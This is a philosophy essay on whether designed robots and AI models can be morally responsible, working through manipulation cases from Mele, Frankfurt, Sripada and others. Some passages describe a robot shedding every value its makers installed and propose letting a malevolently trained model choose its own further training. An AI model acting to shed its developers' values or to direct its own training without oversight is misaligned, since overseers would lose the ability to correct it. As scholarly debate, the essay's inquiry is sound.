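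Then the robot starts work on a real ward. One patient is thirsty, but his lamp is broken. Another is asleep and not thirsty, but she has rolled onto her call button. The robot rates the sleeper's bed 0.8 and the thirsty man's bed 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it takes the water to the sleeper. The reward function would have scored that visit 0 and a visit to the thirsty man 1.

If the engineers switched the training program off before the robot started work, the reward function no longer affects anything, and the robot will go on preferring lit lamps however many thirsty patients it passes. If they left the program running, the first wasted trip cuts *a* to 0.32 and the second cuts it to 0.128. The sleeper's bed then has a lower rating than the thirsty man's, so the robot goes to the thirsty man.

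This causes two problems for Hakli and Mäkelä. First, the robot started with no preferences and still learned, because the training program changed its weights whether or not it was motivated to learn. Second, the robot needed some initial behaviour, but random movement was enough. They could answer that the robot's original set-up is a built-in tendency. But not every tendency is a pro-attitude, since water tends to run downhill without wanting to.

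The other problem concerns the intentional stance, which Hakli and Mäkelä rely on when they count the reward function as a pro-attitude. Anyone who takes that stance towards the ward robot after its training will predict its behaviour best by supposing that it wants to visit lit lamps. Supposing that it wants reward would give wrong predictions whenever a lamp was lit but no one was thirsty, or someone was thirsty but no lamp was lit.

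The example does not show that the robot is free, though. With the training program off, the robot can't shed its liking for lamps, which it never arranged to have. If this liking is an attitude at all, it is compelled, even though nobody chose it. So the premise may still hold in a revised form, in which the goal the robot can't shed is whatever training happened to leave behind. If the training program is on, its corrections remove the liking without any reflection by the robot.

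The line between being trained and learning for oneself may not be sharp. Mele describes a small boy, Mickey, who is not yet responsible for anything but has changed his behaviour after learning from some of its consequences. Mele thinks this gives Mickey some control over his own values, though less than responsibility requires. Someone who thinks robots can be responsible could claim the same control for a machine that learns from the results of its actions. But the water-carrying robot has only two weights and cannot reflect, so we cannot tell from it whether a reflective robot would still have a goal it could not shed.

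### How language models get their character

People already describe language models as having characters. A developer first trains a model to predict text, which teaches it to imitate many kinds of writer, and then trains it further so that it usually answers as one assistant. Some developers publish documents describing the character they are aiming for.

Developers call part of this later work character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, describe it as a critical part of what companies do to a model after its initial training, but say that academic research has hardly studied it. They fine-tuned three publicly available models, training them further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, with 11 personas that included humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones. Their method draws on Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the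 training, and adds synthetic introspective text. They report that this shapes a persona more effectively than giving the model standing instructions or adjusting its internal activity while it runs.

To test whether the character had really changed, Maiya and colleagues examined the models' revealed preferences, the preferences shown by their choices. They found clear changes across the character as a whole, with little or no effect on general abilities as measured by common benchmarks. A model can therefore have much the same abilities whether its character is caring or malevolent, which fits Hakli and Mäkelä's assumption that an agent's capacities are distinct from the values it uses them to serve.

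These results show that a model's character is not fixed in the sense of being unchangeable. But the researchers chose the personas and did the training, so the change resembles the overnight update that replaced the care robot's love of punctuality. The introspective text complicates this a little because it means the training involved something like reflection, though that reflection served a persona somebody else had picked. Beth's critical reflection also supported the values the brainwashers gave her, and Mele did not count that as self-government.

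To test whether a model can shed a value, researchers might train it to be malevolent and then give it time to reflect and the power to choose its own further training. If it came to judge malevolence wrong, trained itself out of it, and afterwards behaved differently on unrelated tasks, it would have shed a value that others had installed. A change of mind within one conversation would be much weaker evidence, because if the model's weights stay the same, its next conversation starts from the same trained character, apart from any notes it has kept. Character training is not evidence either way, since a model that others can easily change might or might not be able to change itself.

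### A standard that learning cannot reach

Sripada makes a more exact case for fixity in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a talk about whether any agent built on reinforcement learning can be responsible. Learning needs a criterion of success, and an agent can't learn a new criterion through the same process that the criterion governs. In Sripada's toy example, an agent gets a reward of 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. It might choose grapes by accident, or because it is wrong about which path leads to them. But if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it can only choose cheese. Likewise, an agent whose reward function favours bad things can't "knowingly and competently" do good ones instead, and it can't learn a better reward function. Sripada concludes that, intuitively, it is not responsible for the bad things it does.

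Sripada considers several ways to free the agent from its fixed reward function. Putting the agent in a larger, more complicated world leaves the reward function unchanged, and adding randomness only makes the agent less predictable. Engineers could add a higher-order reward function that selects among ordinary ones, but the agent could not change the higher-order function.

A more interesting suggestion is to give the agent the very abstract aim of doing whatever morality requires, and the ability to reason about what that is. The agent might start out believing that it is permissible to deceive others for its own advantage, ask whether it could will this principle as a universal law, and then give the principle up. Sripada replies that another agent might aim to do whatever its own interests require. This agent could follow the same reasoning and reach the same conclusion about what morality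 requires, but that conclusion would not motivate it.

Sripada thinks it is a mistake to infer that aims converge because beliefs do, since the comparison matches up the wrong things. In Bayesian learning, people who start with different degrees of confidence in a claim come to agree if they see enough evidence, as long as nobody started out completely certain. But degrees of confidence correspond to what a reinforcement learner learns, such as how much reward each action brings. The reward function corresponds to the rule that scores beliefs for accuracy, and Bayesian learning doesn't change that rule either.

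Sripada's argument is persuasive for an agent that seeks what its reward function rewards. Sripada assumes that the agent does this, and calls the reward function its "North Star". The water-carrying robot is a problem for this assumption. Sripada could say that the robot goes to the sleeper because it is mistaken about where the reward is. But if its training is over and it simply likes lamps, it is mistaken only by its engineers' standard. The argument therefore does not apply to an agent whose learned aims have become independent of the reward that shaped them.

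The argument also gives design no special role. Sripada says that either a designer or biology may set the reward function, and infers that if humans are reinforcement learners, they are not truly responsible either. Whether humans are reinforcement learners is, for Sripada, an open empirical question. Defenders of the design argument can use this account to show that robots have fixed goals, but they then risk losing the contrast between robots and humans.

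### A machine that rewrites itself

One defence of the design argument is that a robot could not escape its makers' goals by editing its own program. The robot must decide which edits to make, and it will decide by the standards its makers gave it. If it edits those standards, it does so by other standards that also came from its makers. Every judgement it makes traces back to the original design, however often it rewrites itself.

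Weimer says a brainwasher can instill new values without making the victim unable to reflect on them. The brainwasher can instead make them so central to her identity that she usually judges the rest of her life by them and seldom judges them by anything else. Weimer thinks this is what happens to Beth. An engineer could entrench a robot's values in the same way without locking any of them.

But an agent can still criticise a value that it usually leaves unquestioned. Suppose the care robot starts with three values: punctuality, obedience and its patients' comfort. It notices that haste hurts people, and stops valuing punctuality out of concern for their comfort. It finds that patients are calmer when staff tell them the truth, and comes to value honesty for its own sake. When it realises that obedience has led it to mislead patients, it gives up obedience too. Honest conversations with patients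 who choose painful exercises then convince it that it should respect their choices and that it was wrong to value comfort for its own sake, which leaves it with none of its original values.

At every step the robot judged by values it held at the time, and its makers had supplied all the values it held at the first step. So the regress argument is correct that the history of its values leads back to its makers. But the robot has shed every installed value, so none of them was unsheddable. Athena is in a similar position, since she too begins by judging some of her unchosen values by other unchosen values. Anyone who agrees with Mele about Athena has to accept that judging by standards one did not choose can be enough for autonomy.

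The regress has more force against a robot with one supreme standard that decides all its edits and can never be revised. Sripada's agent with a higher-order reward function is such a robot. The force of the regress therefore depends in large part on whether a robot's values form a hierarchy with a single goal at the top or a collection in which any value can be criticized in light of the others. A robot doesn't have to have the hierarchy, though a manufacturer might well prefer it.

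Someone who accepts the regress can still allow an exception for a "weak" design, one so general that it steers the robot without controlling it. For example, an engineer might build a robot to be of some use to the people it meets, and leave it to find out what is useful and to whom. If the design's influence is small enough, the robot might have enough freedom to be responsible. But it is hard to say how small the influence must be, or even how to measure it.

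Gudmunsen is pessimistic about even the most general design, a robot whose function is to decide its own function. The designer would have to give it a brain to think for itself, eyes to see for itself, and so on. These parts determine what the robot can do and how, and Gudmunsen concludes that the details of its actions would still trace back to the act of design. This may matter if the source of an action determines who is responsible for it. But it has little bearing on compulsion, because a robot that can't fly because it has no wings doesn't therefore have a value it can't shed.

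How general a goal is does not determine whether an agent can shed it. Sripada's selfish agent is stuck with the aim of doing whatever its own interests require, which is about as general as an aim can be. A robot designed only to fold towels, however, might be able to lose interest in towels. Weak design therefore does not answer the argument from compulsion unless the robot can also give up its general aim. Weak design might still help in another way, since Hakli and Mäkelä ask only for autonomy "at least in some measure", and a robot with a very general aim has a great deal left to decide for itself.

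### Hunger, love and the soldier's son

Humans also have attitudes they cannot shed. Nobody can permanently stop feeling hungry just by deciding to. Gudmunsen adds that people have no choice about desiring sugar and salt, and that danger and newborn babies trigger evolved responses that move people to act. Most parents could not stop loving their children by any effort they could bring themselves to make, and they did not choose to love them in the first place.

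Suppose a father bribes an examiner out of love for his daughter. He cannot shed this love and did not arrange its hold on him, so it seems to be compelled in Mele's sense. If nobody acts autonomously from a compelled attitude, the father isn't to blame for the bribe. That is very hard to believe. Either he is less responsible than almost everyone would think, or the premise about compelled attitudes is too strong.

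A defender could weaken the premise by distinguishing between shedding a desire and refusing to act on it. A hunger striker stays hungry but refuses to eat. The father could have gone on loving his daughter without bribing anyone. An attitude would then threaten responsibility only if the agent could neither shed nor resist it. That seems a better premise, but it makes the case against robots harder to prove. A robot with one supreme goal has nothing that could give it a reason to resist that goal, but a robot that also cares about honesty or its patients' wishes may be able to refuse to act on a goal it cannot shed.

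Mele proposed a different distinction in 1993, when discussing Alice. According to Weimer, Mele held that someone autonomously keeps a desire only if she either can shed it or does not rationally judge it best to shed it. Alice thinks she would be better off without her craving, but the father doesn't think that about his love. This fits the common feeling that addiction traps people in a way that love doesn't. Meeting the condition does not prove that a desire is autonomous, since the condition is only necessary, and Mele left it out of the 1995 theory that Hakli and Mäkelä use. If they adopted it, a robot content with its goal would meet it, as the father does. They could object that engineers also installed the robot's contentment, but that objection would depend on where the contentment came from rather than on the robot's inability to shed its goal.

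Hakli and Mäkelä offer the soldier's son, the mercenary who turns pacifist, as someone who can shed his values in a way a robot can't. But his change began when he started to feel uncomfortable about killing, and he did not choose that discomfort. He may have rejected everything his father taught him because of an aversion to killing that he could not have given up even if he had tried.

Sripada's account of attachment suggests how this could happen in a reinforcement learner. Someone finds displays of athletic skill and the company of his father and friends rewarding. Through these he becomes attached to a football team, the Detroit Lions, and the team itself becomes rewarding. He could presumably lose interest in football later and still enjoy company and skill as much as before. The soldier's son might have become attached to the army through his father in the same way, then broken with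 it when the killing became unbearable.

A robot with a fixed reward function could change this deeply. Hakli and Mäkelä find it hard to imagine a robot that got bored with factory work and took up maths, but an engineer who wanted one could try rewarding it for novelty. They also imagine a robot that used to think war was right, realised that it only causes suffering, and now supports peace. If its reward function had always counted suffering against an action, the robot might come to support peace by learning more about war.

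The contrast between the mercenary and the robot is therefore uneven, because it compares his learned values with the robot's most basic goal. Both might be able to revise what they learned but not whatever made the learning possible. To restore the contrast, Hakli and Mäkelä would have to show that humans can shed even their most basic attitudes, or that it matters whether those attitudes came from an engineer or from an ordinary human birth and childhood.

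## Whether an agent's past matters to its responsibility

If a robot and a human have the same character and are equally able or unable to change it, the only difference the design argument can rely on is where their characters came from. The argument then works only if origins can matter to responsibility when two agents' present make-up is the same.

An agent's past plainly matters to its responsibility in one way. Suppose two drunk drivers crash. One got drunk by choice and then took the car, while other people forced tequila down the second driver's throat and sat him in the driver's seat. Only the first is to blame. Mele discusses this example, which comes from Michael McKenna, in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation, and Minutelings* (2013), and notes that even Harry Frankfurt's non-historical view allows for this difference. The first driver's blame for the crash derives from his blame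 for drinking. Philosophers disagree about whether the past matters to *direct* responsibility, which does not derive wholly from responsibility for something else.

Mele's 2025 paper states the historical view in terms of an agent's "internal condition", which is everything true of his psychology when he acts, leaving out how he came to be that way. On this view, an agent is sometimes directly responsible for an action partly because of how he got into his internal condition. If he had got into the same condition in a certain other way and done the same thing, he would not have been responsible.

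The historical view claims only that an agent's past sometimes matters to its responsibility. One convincing pair of cases would establish this, but it wouldn't settle which histories undermine responsibility. Someone could therefore accept the historical view and still think that being built by engineers doesn't undermine a robot's responsibility.

### Why the past might not count

Frankfurt thinks an agent's past stops mattering to responsibility once the agent wholeheartedly endorses a desire that fits with the rest of his attitudes. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, explains the view with Frankfurt's examples of two addicts who will each take a drug whatever they think about it. One is glad to have the craving, while the other hates it and would get rid of it if she could. Frankfurt can blame the willing addict and excuse the unwilling one without asking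 how either became addicted.

Frankfurt's reason, in a passage Gudmunsen quotes, is that circumstances beyond our control inevitably shape all of us, and can even change a person radically without ending his responsibility. He adds that a manipulator might, without paradox, create a morally free agent.

Gary Watson reaches the same conclusion. He finds it hard to see how being determined by someone's purpose could differ from being determined by nature in a way that bears on freedom. If a designer's plan took away an agent's freedom, natural causes would too. Watson also offers an explanation of why some histories sound so damaging to responsibility. Saying only that scientists fixed a woman's values leaves out what she is now like. Once we add that she reasons well, understands other people and acts on her own judgement, she may seem responsible after all. If she doesn't, Watson thinks the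 scientists must have failed to give her some capacity that responsibility requires. Hakli and Mäkelä stipulate that their robot has all of these capacities, so on Watson's view it would be responsible.

Critics of Frankfurt ask where a person's endorsement of a desire gets its authority. If brainwashers implanted both the desire and the endorsement, it seems odd that the endorsement could make the desire her own. Talbert tries to avoid this problem by emphasizing whether the agent treated something as a reason, rather than whether she endorsed her desire. If I knowingly injure you to get something I want, I show how little your well-being matters to me. Blame is a response to that ill will, which you can detect without knowing how I became callous.

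This account can still excuse many victims of manipulation. In the thriller *The Manchurian Candidate*, brainwashers make soldiers speak and move in certain ways by bypassing their values and their powers of reflection. Talbert excuses the soldiers because what they do expresses no judgement of their own. Talbert treats bare urges similarly, using an example from Warren Quinn, who imagined being disposed to turn on any radio he saw, though he had no interest in music, news or even avoiding silence. An overwhelming urge of this kind may excuse someone whether or not a scientist caused it.

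Talbert's account would excuse the care robot if a hidden command closed its gripper on the patient's arm. But if the robot understood that the grip would hurt her and judged that her pain mattered less than its schedule, it showed her the disregard that blame responds to. On this account, it doesn't matter who made the robot put its schedule first.

### A killer's values overnight

Mele's main example against this view comes from *Manipulated Agents* (2019). De Marco and Cyr (2024) quote it in their survey of such examples, *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. In the example, Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he enjoyed torturing animals but was not wholehearted about it, so he freely set out to become wholehearted. He succeeded, and today he stalked and killed a homeless man.

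Sally went to bed last night as one of the kindest people on Earth. Her character left no room for even a desire to seriously injure anyone. While she slept, a team of psychologists erased the values that ruled out such a desire and implanted Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, whom she had always found unpleasant. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits her values perfectly. She sees no good reason not to kill him if she can get away with it, makes a plan, and kills him that afternoon.

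Sally now meets Frankfurt's conditions just as well as Chuck does, so Frankfurt has to hold her responsible if he holds Chuck responsible. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible and Sally isn't. If they are right, the difference must lie in their pasts. In the version that Mele thinks strongest, the manipulated person had also worked hard to become kind, so the psychologists destroy something she had achieved.

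Someone might excuse Sally without mentioning her past. On some theories, a responsible agent must be able to do the right thing for the right reasons, and the operation may have left Sally unable to do so. A case in which someone's values are changed for the better tests this explanation. Mele describes Art, who over the years made himself so generous that he could not refuse a homeless child's reasonable request for help. Bart had made himself a "selfish jerk" who enjoyed humiliating the homeless. Last night someone replaced Bart's values with Art's, and this morning each man helps a homeless child. Bart acts rightly and for good reasons, so on these theories he deserves as much credit as Art. Anyone who thinks he deserves less has to appeal to his history. But intuitions about Bart may be less firm than those about Sally, since undeserved praise does little harm.

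Anger at the psychologists could also be distorting people's judgement of Sally. To check for this, De Marco and Cyr discuss Natalie, who was as sweet as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm gave her similar murderous values in her sleep. If Natalie seems blameless too, the judgement that Sally is blameless doesn't depend on anger at the psychologists. In a real case a little like Natalie's, a brain tumour turned a man into a paedophile, and the paedophilia disappeared after surgeons removed the tumour.

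Other sudden changes do not seem to excuse people, though. Some new parents and religious converts report that their values changed radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, yet people still praise and blame them. McKenna regards these as the closest compatibilists can get to ordinary cases that support the view that manipulated agents are responsible. These cases suggest that an uncontrolled change of values does not by itself remove responsibility. In Sally's case, it may matter that her new values were so opposed to her old ones and that she had no time to respond to the new ones.

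### Is Sally really blameless?

Talbert would blame Sally and gives three arguments for this. They use an earlier version of the story, in which Beth, the brainwashed philosopher, is in Sally's place.

One argument for blaming Beth is based on her victim's resentment. Suppose Beth's implanted ambition leads her to injure Ann deliberately to delay Ann's research. Beth is calm and reflective, and she acts out of contempt. If she is beyond blame, Ann has to treat the injury like an accident or an attack by a wild animal. Talbert thinks that denying Ann her resentment ignores the wrong done to her.

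Another argument is that if manipulation excuses Beth at first, it seems to excuse her for good. Mele sometimes says that a manipulated agent is not responsible "for a time", but Talbert asks what could change during that time. Beth already has an adult's understanding and is content with her new values. If she later examines them, she will do so with a mind that the brainwashers shaped. Yet it is hard to believe that she could live for ten years after the operation without doing anything that deserved praise or blame.

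The third argument is about Chuck, who seems more responsible than the manipulated Beth because he made himself a wholehearted killer. But only someone already attracted to that life would have chosen it, and Chuck did not choose to be attracted to it. If he has to be responsible for becoming a killer, it is unclear why he doesn't also have to be responsible for wanting to become one, and so on without end. Watson made a similar point about Robert Alton Harris, a real murderer who had suffered terrible abuse as a child. Even if Harris had deliberately chosen a life of crime, the self that chose it would already have been damaged.

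The argument about Chuck is strong against anyone who thinks that responsible people must have created their own characters. It is weaker against someone who claims only that certain events in a person's past rule out responsibility. On that view, Sally could be excused because the psychologists overturned her values, but Chuck has no such excuse, however he came by his first cruel impulses.

The argument from Ann's resentment depends on what blame is. If blame only registers ill will, Sally's past doesn't matter, because she does have contempt for George's life. McKenna, in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, is concerned with "basic desert", on which a blameworthy person deserves blame just for how she acted, not because blaming her would do any good. Someone who sees blame as a burden that must be deserved may think it unfair to impose it on Sally. In *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive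 Compatibilism*, McKenna (2021) suggests that Frankfurt's defenders may not share Mele's intuition about manipulated agents because they conceive of responsibility differently. Some of the disagreement about robots may have the same source. It could be fitting to resent a robot's contempt for a patient even if it would be unfair to make the robot suffer for it.

### Hard-line and soft-line replies

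Incompatibilists have used cases like Sally's to attack compatibilism. They argue that the victim is not responsible, that she does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, and that such a person is therefore not responsible either. McKenna distinguishes a *hard-line* reply, that the victim is responsible, from a *soft-line* reply, that she isn't but differs from ordinary people in some relevant way. Frankfurt and Watson take the hard line on Sally. Mele takes the soft line, excusing her because of her history.

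De Marco and Cyr point out that a philosopher can take the hard line on one case and the soft line on another. They also describe what many regard as the main difficulty for soft-line replies, which is that an opponent can probably invent a new victim who meets whatever condition the compatibilist says the original victim fails to meet. Frankfurt avoids this difficulty, but he has to accept a verdict about Sally that strikes many people as wrong.

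Hard-liners can make that verdict easier to accept in several ways. McKenna has argued that a manipulated agent may be as responsible for her actions as a similar agent who was not manipulated, but responsible for fewer things, because she is not responsible for the character she acts from. Cyr argues that compatibilists must hold that some victims of manipulation are responsible to a lesser degree. A designed robot could likewise be to blame for breaking the patient's arm but not for caring so much about punctuality, or it could be somewhat less to blame than a human nurse with the same attitude.

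John Martin Fischer suggests, more radically, that people who excuse manipulated agents are really noticing a lack of autonomy, and that responsibility doesn't require autonomy. If he is right, Hakli and Mäkelä's first premise is false, at least on the demanding sense of autonomy that their second premise requires. Even if they showed that every robot lacks autonomy, they would not have shown that any robot lacks responsibility.

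### Mele's four conditions

In *Manipulated Agents*, Mele also draws a four-part condition from cases like Sally's. An agent is excused for an act if all four parts hold. First, his long-standing values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing. Second, he was responsible for having those values. Third, manipulators have just transformed them so that the act attracts him, and he neither consented to the change nor was responsible for it. Fourth, the change leaves him unable to bring himself to do otherwise, or able to do otherwise only because of the implanted values.

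This kind of inability resembles the one Martin Luther expressed when he said he could do no other than protest. He was physically able to leave the room, but he could not bring himself to do so because of his convictions.

A woman who had made herself kind before the psychologists changed her meets all four conditions, but a newly built care robot meets none, because it had no values before its engineers gave it some.

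A robot that has worked for years comes closer to meeting Mele's four-part condition. Suppose the care robot has always been gentle, and one night somebody installs values that make it cruel. This seems very similar to what happened to Sally. But the condition also requires that the robot was morally responsible for its earlier gentleness, so it can excuse a robot only if robots can be responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore cannot use it to show that no robot can be responsible.

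An agent who fails to meet the four conditions may still not be responsible, since Mele offers them as only one way of losing responsibility. The conditions may also need adjusting. De Marco (2021), in *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion*, argues for revising views that excuse a manipulated agent partly because he acquired his attitudes in a bad way. Deletion could cause trouble for such views. Suppose the psychologists had implanted nothing in Sally and had only removed her kindness, so that nothing held back her old dislike of George. She would then act on an attitude she had acquired in the ordinary way, but she would seem no more to blame than in the original case.

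### Good histories and bad ones

Mele's condition is negative, meaning a responsible agent must *lack* a certain kind of history. This matters for robots because any positive condition, which would require the agent to *have* a certain kind of history, implies that no agent can be responsible for the first thing it ever does.

The simplest positive condition Mele considers is his own condition plus a requirement that the agent has acted at least once before. As Mele says, this requirement adds very little to an account of what responsibility is. The care robot could meet it by opening a door.

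John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defend a much richer positive condition. On their view, an agent must own the "mechanism" that produces an action, such as her ordinary capacity for practical reasoning, and she comes to own it by "taking responsibility" for it. Taking responsibility consists in having certain beliefs about herself, and need not involve a ceremony or a decision. She must believe that her choices make a difference in the world and that she is an apt target for "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude. She must also base these beliefs on her evidence, and this requirement can make her history relevant. A child might meet it by noticing that when she snatches a toy, her playmate cries and people get angry with her.

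A robot could leave the factory believing that people may fairly resent what it does. If taking responsibility requires evidence from its own past actions, this belief would not yet be enough. But after some months on a ward, it might have seen patients wince when it gripped too hard and heard nurses complain about its haste. It would then have much the same kind of evidence as the child. So Fischer and Ravizza's condition would delay the robot's responsibility without ruling it out, unless something about its design kept it from basing its view of itself on this evidence.

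Mele doubts that the history of the belief matters even this much. He imagines Phil, a kind man who has long believed, on philosophical grounds, that nobody is an appropriate target for reactive attitudes. One night brain surgery gives Phil the opposite belief. The next day he spends several hours helping to build a house for charity, as he often does, and this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Few people would say that the surgical origin of his belief makes him undeserving of it. Unlike Sally's surgeons, Phil's leave his kindness alone. His case suggests that installing a true belief about oneself threatens responsibility much less than replacing the values one acts on.

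Fischer and McKenna both replied to *Manipulated Agents* in 2021. Fischer agrees with Mele that responsibility depends on history but prefers a positive condition, which he supports by analogy with other historical phenomena. To take an invented example, a banknote is genuine only if the right authority issued it, and a perfect copy is not genuine even if no criminal was involved in making it. Responsibility may likewise require the right origin, not merely the absence of a wrong one. However, the analogy would support the design argument only if being made by engineers were the wrong origin, and Fischer does not think it always is.

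McKenna suggests a smaller change. A responsible agent might need to have a history without severe manipulation or anything else that defeats responsibility. This condition is positive, because an agent with no history cannot meet it, but it requires little more than Mele's does. Mele answered both of them in the same symposium, and in 2025 he still saw no plausible positive condition that would add much to his negative one.

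The table sets out what each view implies for a robot that has all the other capacities needed for responsibility.

| View | The robot's first act | Its later acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-historical view | Can be responsible | Can be responsible |
| Mele's negative condition | Can be responsible | Can be responsible, unless someone has just reversed values for which it was responsible |
| Mele's condition plus an earlier action | Not responsible | Same as under Mele's condition |
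| McKenna's minimal positive condition | Not responsible | Can be responsible, unless something has happened to it that defeats responsibility |
| Fischer and Ravizza's taking responsibility | Not responsible | Can be responsible once its view of itself rests on suitable evidence |

None of these conditions permanently exempts a robot from responsibility simply because engineers built it. A defender of the design argument could object that installing the robot's first values itself defeats responsibility, but that is what the argument has to prove.

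### Agents with no past

Mele accepts only a negative condition because of "instant agents", who come into existence fully formed. One example is Athena, who appears by magic with her values in place. If she is possible and can be responsible for what she does in her first moment, then every positive condition is false.

Athena may not be possible. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by coincidence, an exact physical replica of him. He argued that this "Swampman" would have no thoughts, because it would never have dealt with the things its thoughts were supposed to be about. If he is right, Athena has no thoughts either, and so cannot yet act.

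Minutelings, the grown clones who live for at most a minute, avoid this difficulty. Their makers give them psychological profiles copied from real people, so their beliefs have a causal connection with the world. Mele accepts that they have beliefs, desires and values. Many robots might have a similar connection through their engineers or training data. Davidson's argument therefore gives little reason to deny that a new robot can think.

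Mele then places a minuteling and the person whose profile he shares in exactly similar situations, where each has to make a morally significant decision immediately. The original person is responsible for his decision, but Mele takes no position on whether the minuteling is responsible for his. It isn't clear that the decision is the minuteling's first action. Mele thinks the minuteling and the original are different people, but if they are one person in two places, the minuteling has a long history of acting.

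Mele also explains why people find these cases so hard to judge. The first thing an ordinary child is responsible for is usually small, like helping a playmate find his shoes. In stories about instant agents, the first thing the agent does is an extreme adult act, such as a gruesome murder. Our ordinary experience of blame does not prepare us for this combination. A robot that did something terrible on its first day at work would be hard to judge for the same reason.

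The comparison with children also rules out the principle that an agent is not responsible for an action if he is not responsible for any part of the internal condition that produced it. On this principle, a new robot would not be responsible for its first act, because it is not responsible for any part of its internal condition. But newborn babies are not responsible for anything, so if some of them grow into responsible children, there must be a first action for which each is responsible. The principle would make that first responsible action impossible. Mele suggests that a weaker principle may be true, on which such an agent lacks only "full-blown" responsibility. This would leave the new robot with some responsibility for what it does.

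### Mickey and Mike

In his 2025 paper, Mele looks more closely at that first step. Mickey, a very nice little boy, does something kind for a playmate. He has recently begun to see himself as someone whom others can fairly praise or blame, and this may be the first action for which he is responsible. Mele compares him with two other agents who do the same thing. One is an instant agent with exactly Mickey's psychology, and Mele is as agnostic about this agent's responsibility as he is about the adult minuteling's.

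The other is Mike, a "little rascal" who would certainly have been unkind if manipulators had not replaced his values with Mickey's while he slept. Mele is strongly disinclined to hold Mike responsible for his kindness, even though Mike does not meet the four conditions, since he was never responsible for a long-standing set of values. Mele gives two reasons. First, Mike acted from values that manipulators implanted without his consent, and these were very different from the ones they erased. Second, Mike would have had no chance of doing the good deed without the manipulation.

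McKenna disagrees about such children. In a passage that Mele quotes, McKenna says of a similar pair, Tony and Tara, that it is "just dumb luck what values they start with". Neither child controlled how those values arose, so the values' origin cannot affect whether the child has a first small measure of responsibility. McKenna therefore proposes a non-historical view, "Little Agent Internalism", for beginners alone. The content of a child's first values may still matter, because some values are objectionable enough to impair the child's moral agency.

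In reply, Mele imagines that the manipulators give Mickey the rascal's values instead, and that he gleefully does something unkind the next morning. It seems unfair to blame him. He already had a little control over his earlier values, and he would have been unlikely to be nasty if the manipulators had left him alone.

This is a good reason to think that history can matter even before an agent is responsible for anything. It is also the closest Mele comes to supporting Hakli and Mäkelä, because Mike, like a new robot, was never responsible for the values he started with. But the reasons that excuse Mike apply only partly to a robot. Its engineers install its values without its consent, but they do not replace earlier ones. The robot would also have had no chance of doing what it did without its engineers, but that is because it would not have existed, just as Mickey would not have existed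 without his parents.

McKenna's proposal would not automatically help the robot either. Little Agent Internalism applies to agents who gain their abilities and values gradually, as children do, and not to instant agents, who start with complete moral personalities. A robot that started with simple tendencies and learned about other people over several years would resemble the children, while one that left the factory with an adult's values would resemble the instant agents. Both robots are designed, so on this view how quickly and in what way a robot develops could matter more than whether somebody designed it.

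### Using Mele against robots

Mele's reversal cases support a premise that Hakli and Mäkelä's argument needs. If Sally is less responsible than Chuck, having the right capacities is not always enough for responsibility, and a robot cannot qualify just by passing every test of its present make-up. But the cases describe what someone did to an agent who already existed. The claim that an agent's original character can also reduce its responsibility needs separate support, which Mele's recent work does not provide.

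Hakli and Mäkelä can still rely on Mele's 1995 account of compelled attitudes, but they would then have to address the problem cases of the robot that can revise all its values and the parent who cannot stop loving a child.

Gudmunsen argues that Hakli and Mäkelä also answer the wrong objection. When critics say that humans did not choose their genes or upbringing either, Hakli and Mäkelä reply that determinism is compatible with autonomy. But Frankfurt and Fischer accept that too, and still think that a designed agent can be responsible. Mele likewise expects compatibilists to accept that an agent can be responsible even if a designer fixed its character from the very start, as when a goddess assembles a zygote to produce a particular adult. Gudmunsen concludes that Hakli and Mäkelä need a historical condition that ordinary humans meet and designed agents fail, and that Mele, Fischer and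 McKenna do not offer one.

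## Agents designed from the start, and the comparison with humans

Unlike Sally and Beth, a new robot has no earlier character to lose, so its closest human counterpart is a person whose character someone planned before birth. Philosophers have imagined such people to test whether anyone could be responsible in a deterministic world, and their disagreements also apply to robots.

### Diana and Ernie

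In Mele's zygote case, a goddess named Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen thirty years later. She uses her knowledge of the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe to work out that a zygote (a fertilised egg) made of the right atoms, in a woman named Mary, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She assembles the zygote and leaves it to develop. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, thinks carefully, judges that a certain act would be best, and does it, as Diana intended.

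By compatibilist standards, Ernie is a nearly ideal candidate for moral responsibility. He is mentally healthy, reasons reliably from sound enough beliefs, and has unusually good self-control. None of his relevant attitudes is compelled, and any values he cannot shed do not motivate his actions.

Because of these last two stipulations, Hakli and Mäkelä's argument from compulsion does not apply to Ernie. Anyone who excuses him must think that design can remove responsibility even without compulsion, as the Design Hypothesis implies. To hold him responsible is to accept that at least one thoroughly designed agent can be responsible.

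Mele uses the case to set out the "zygote argument":

1. Because of how his zygote came about in his deterministic universe, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. Ordinary human zygotes in a deterministic universe do not come about in a way that differs from this in any respect that matters to freedom or responsibility.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody is free or morally responsible.

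Mele does not endorse the argument because he is undecided about the first premise, but he sees no way to deny the second. To defend the second premise, he imagines another deterministic universe in which the same zygote forms in Mary in the usual way and Ernie lives exactly the same life. Ernie has no say in either universe over what produced the zygote, what the rest of the world was like at the time, or what the laws of nature are. It is hard to see how he could be responsible in one universe and not in the other.

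One defence of the first premise compares Ernie to a robot. Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, quotes a version that Mele considers, borrowed from the philosopher Tomis Kapitan. On this defence, Diana causes Ernie's behaviour "in much the same way that designers of robots program" their machines. But someone who excuses Ernie because he resembles a robot can't also excuse robots because they resemble Ernie, unless at least one of the two verdicts has independent support.

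### What would excuse Ernie?

Kearns considers three possible explanations for Ernie's supposed lack of responsibility. One is that earlier events determined everything he does. If that is the explanation, the first premise assumes what the argument is supposed to prove, and only incompatibilists will accept it.

Perhaps determinism and Diana's plan excuse Ernie only in combination. If so, the second premise is false, because ordinary people in a deterministic world are not part of any such plan.

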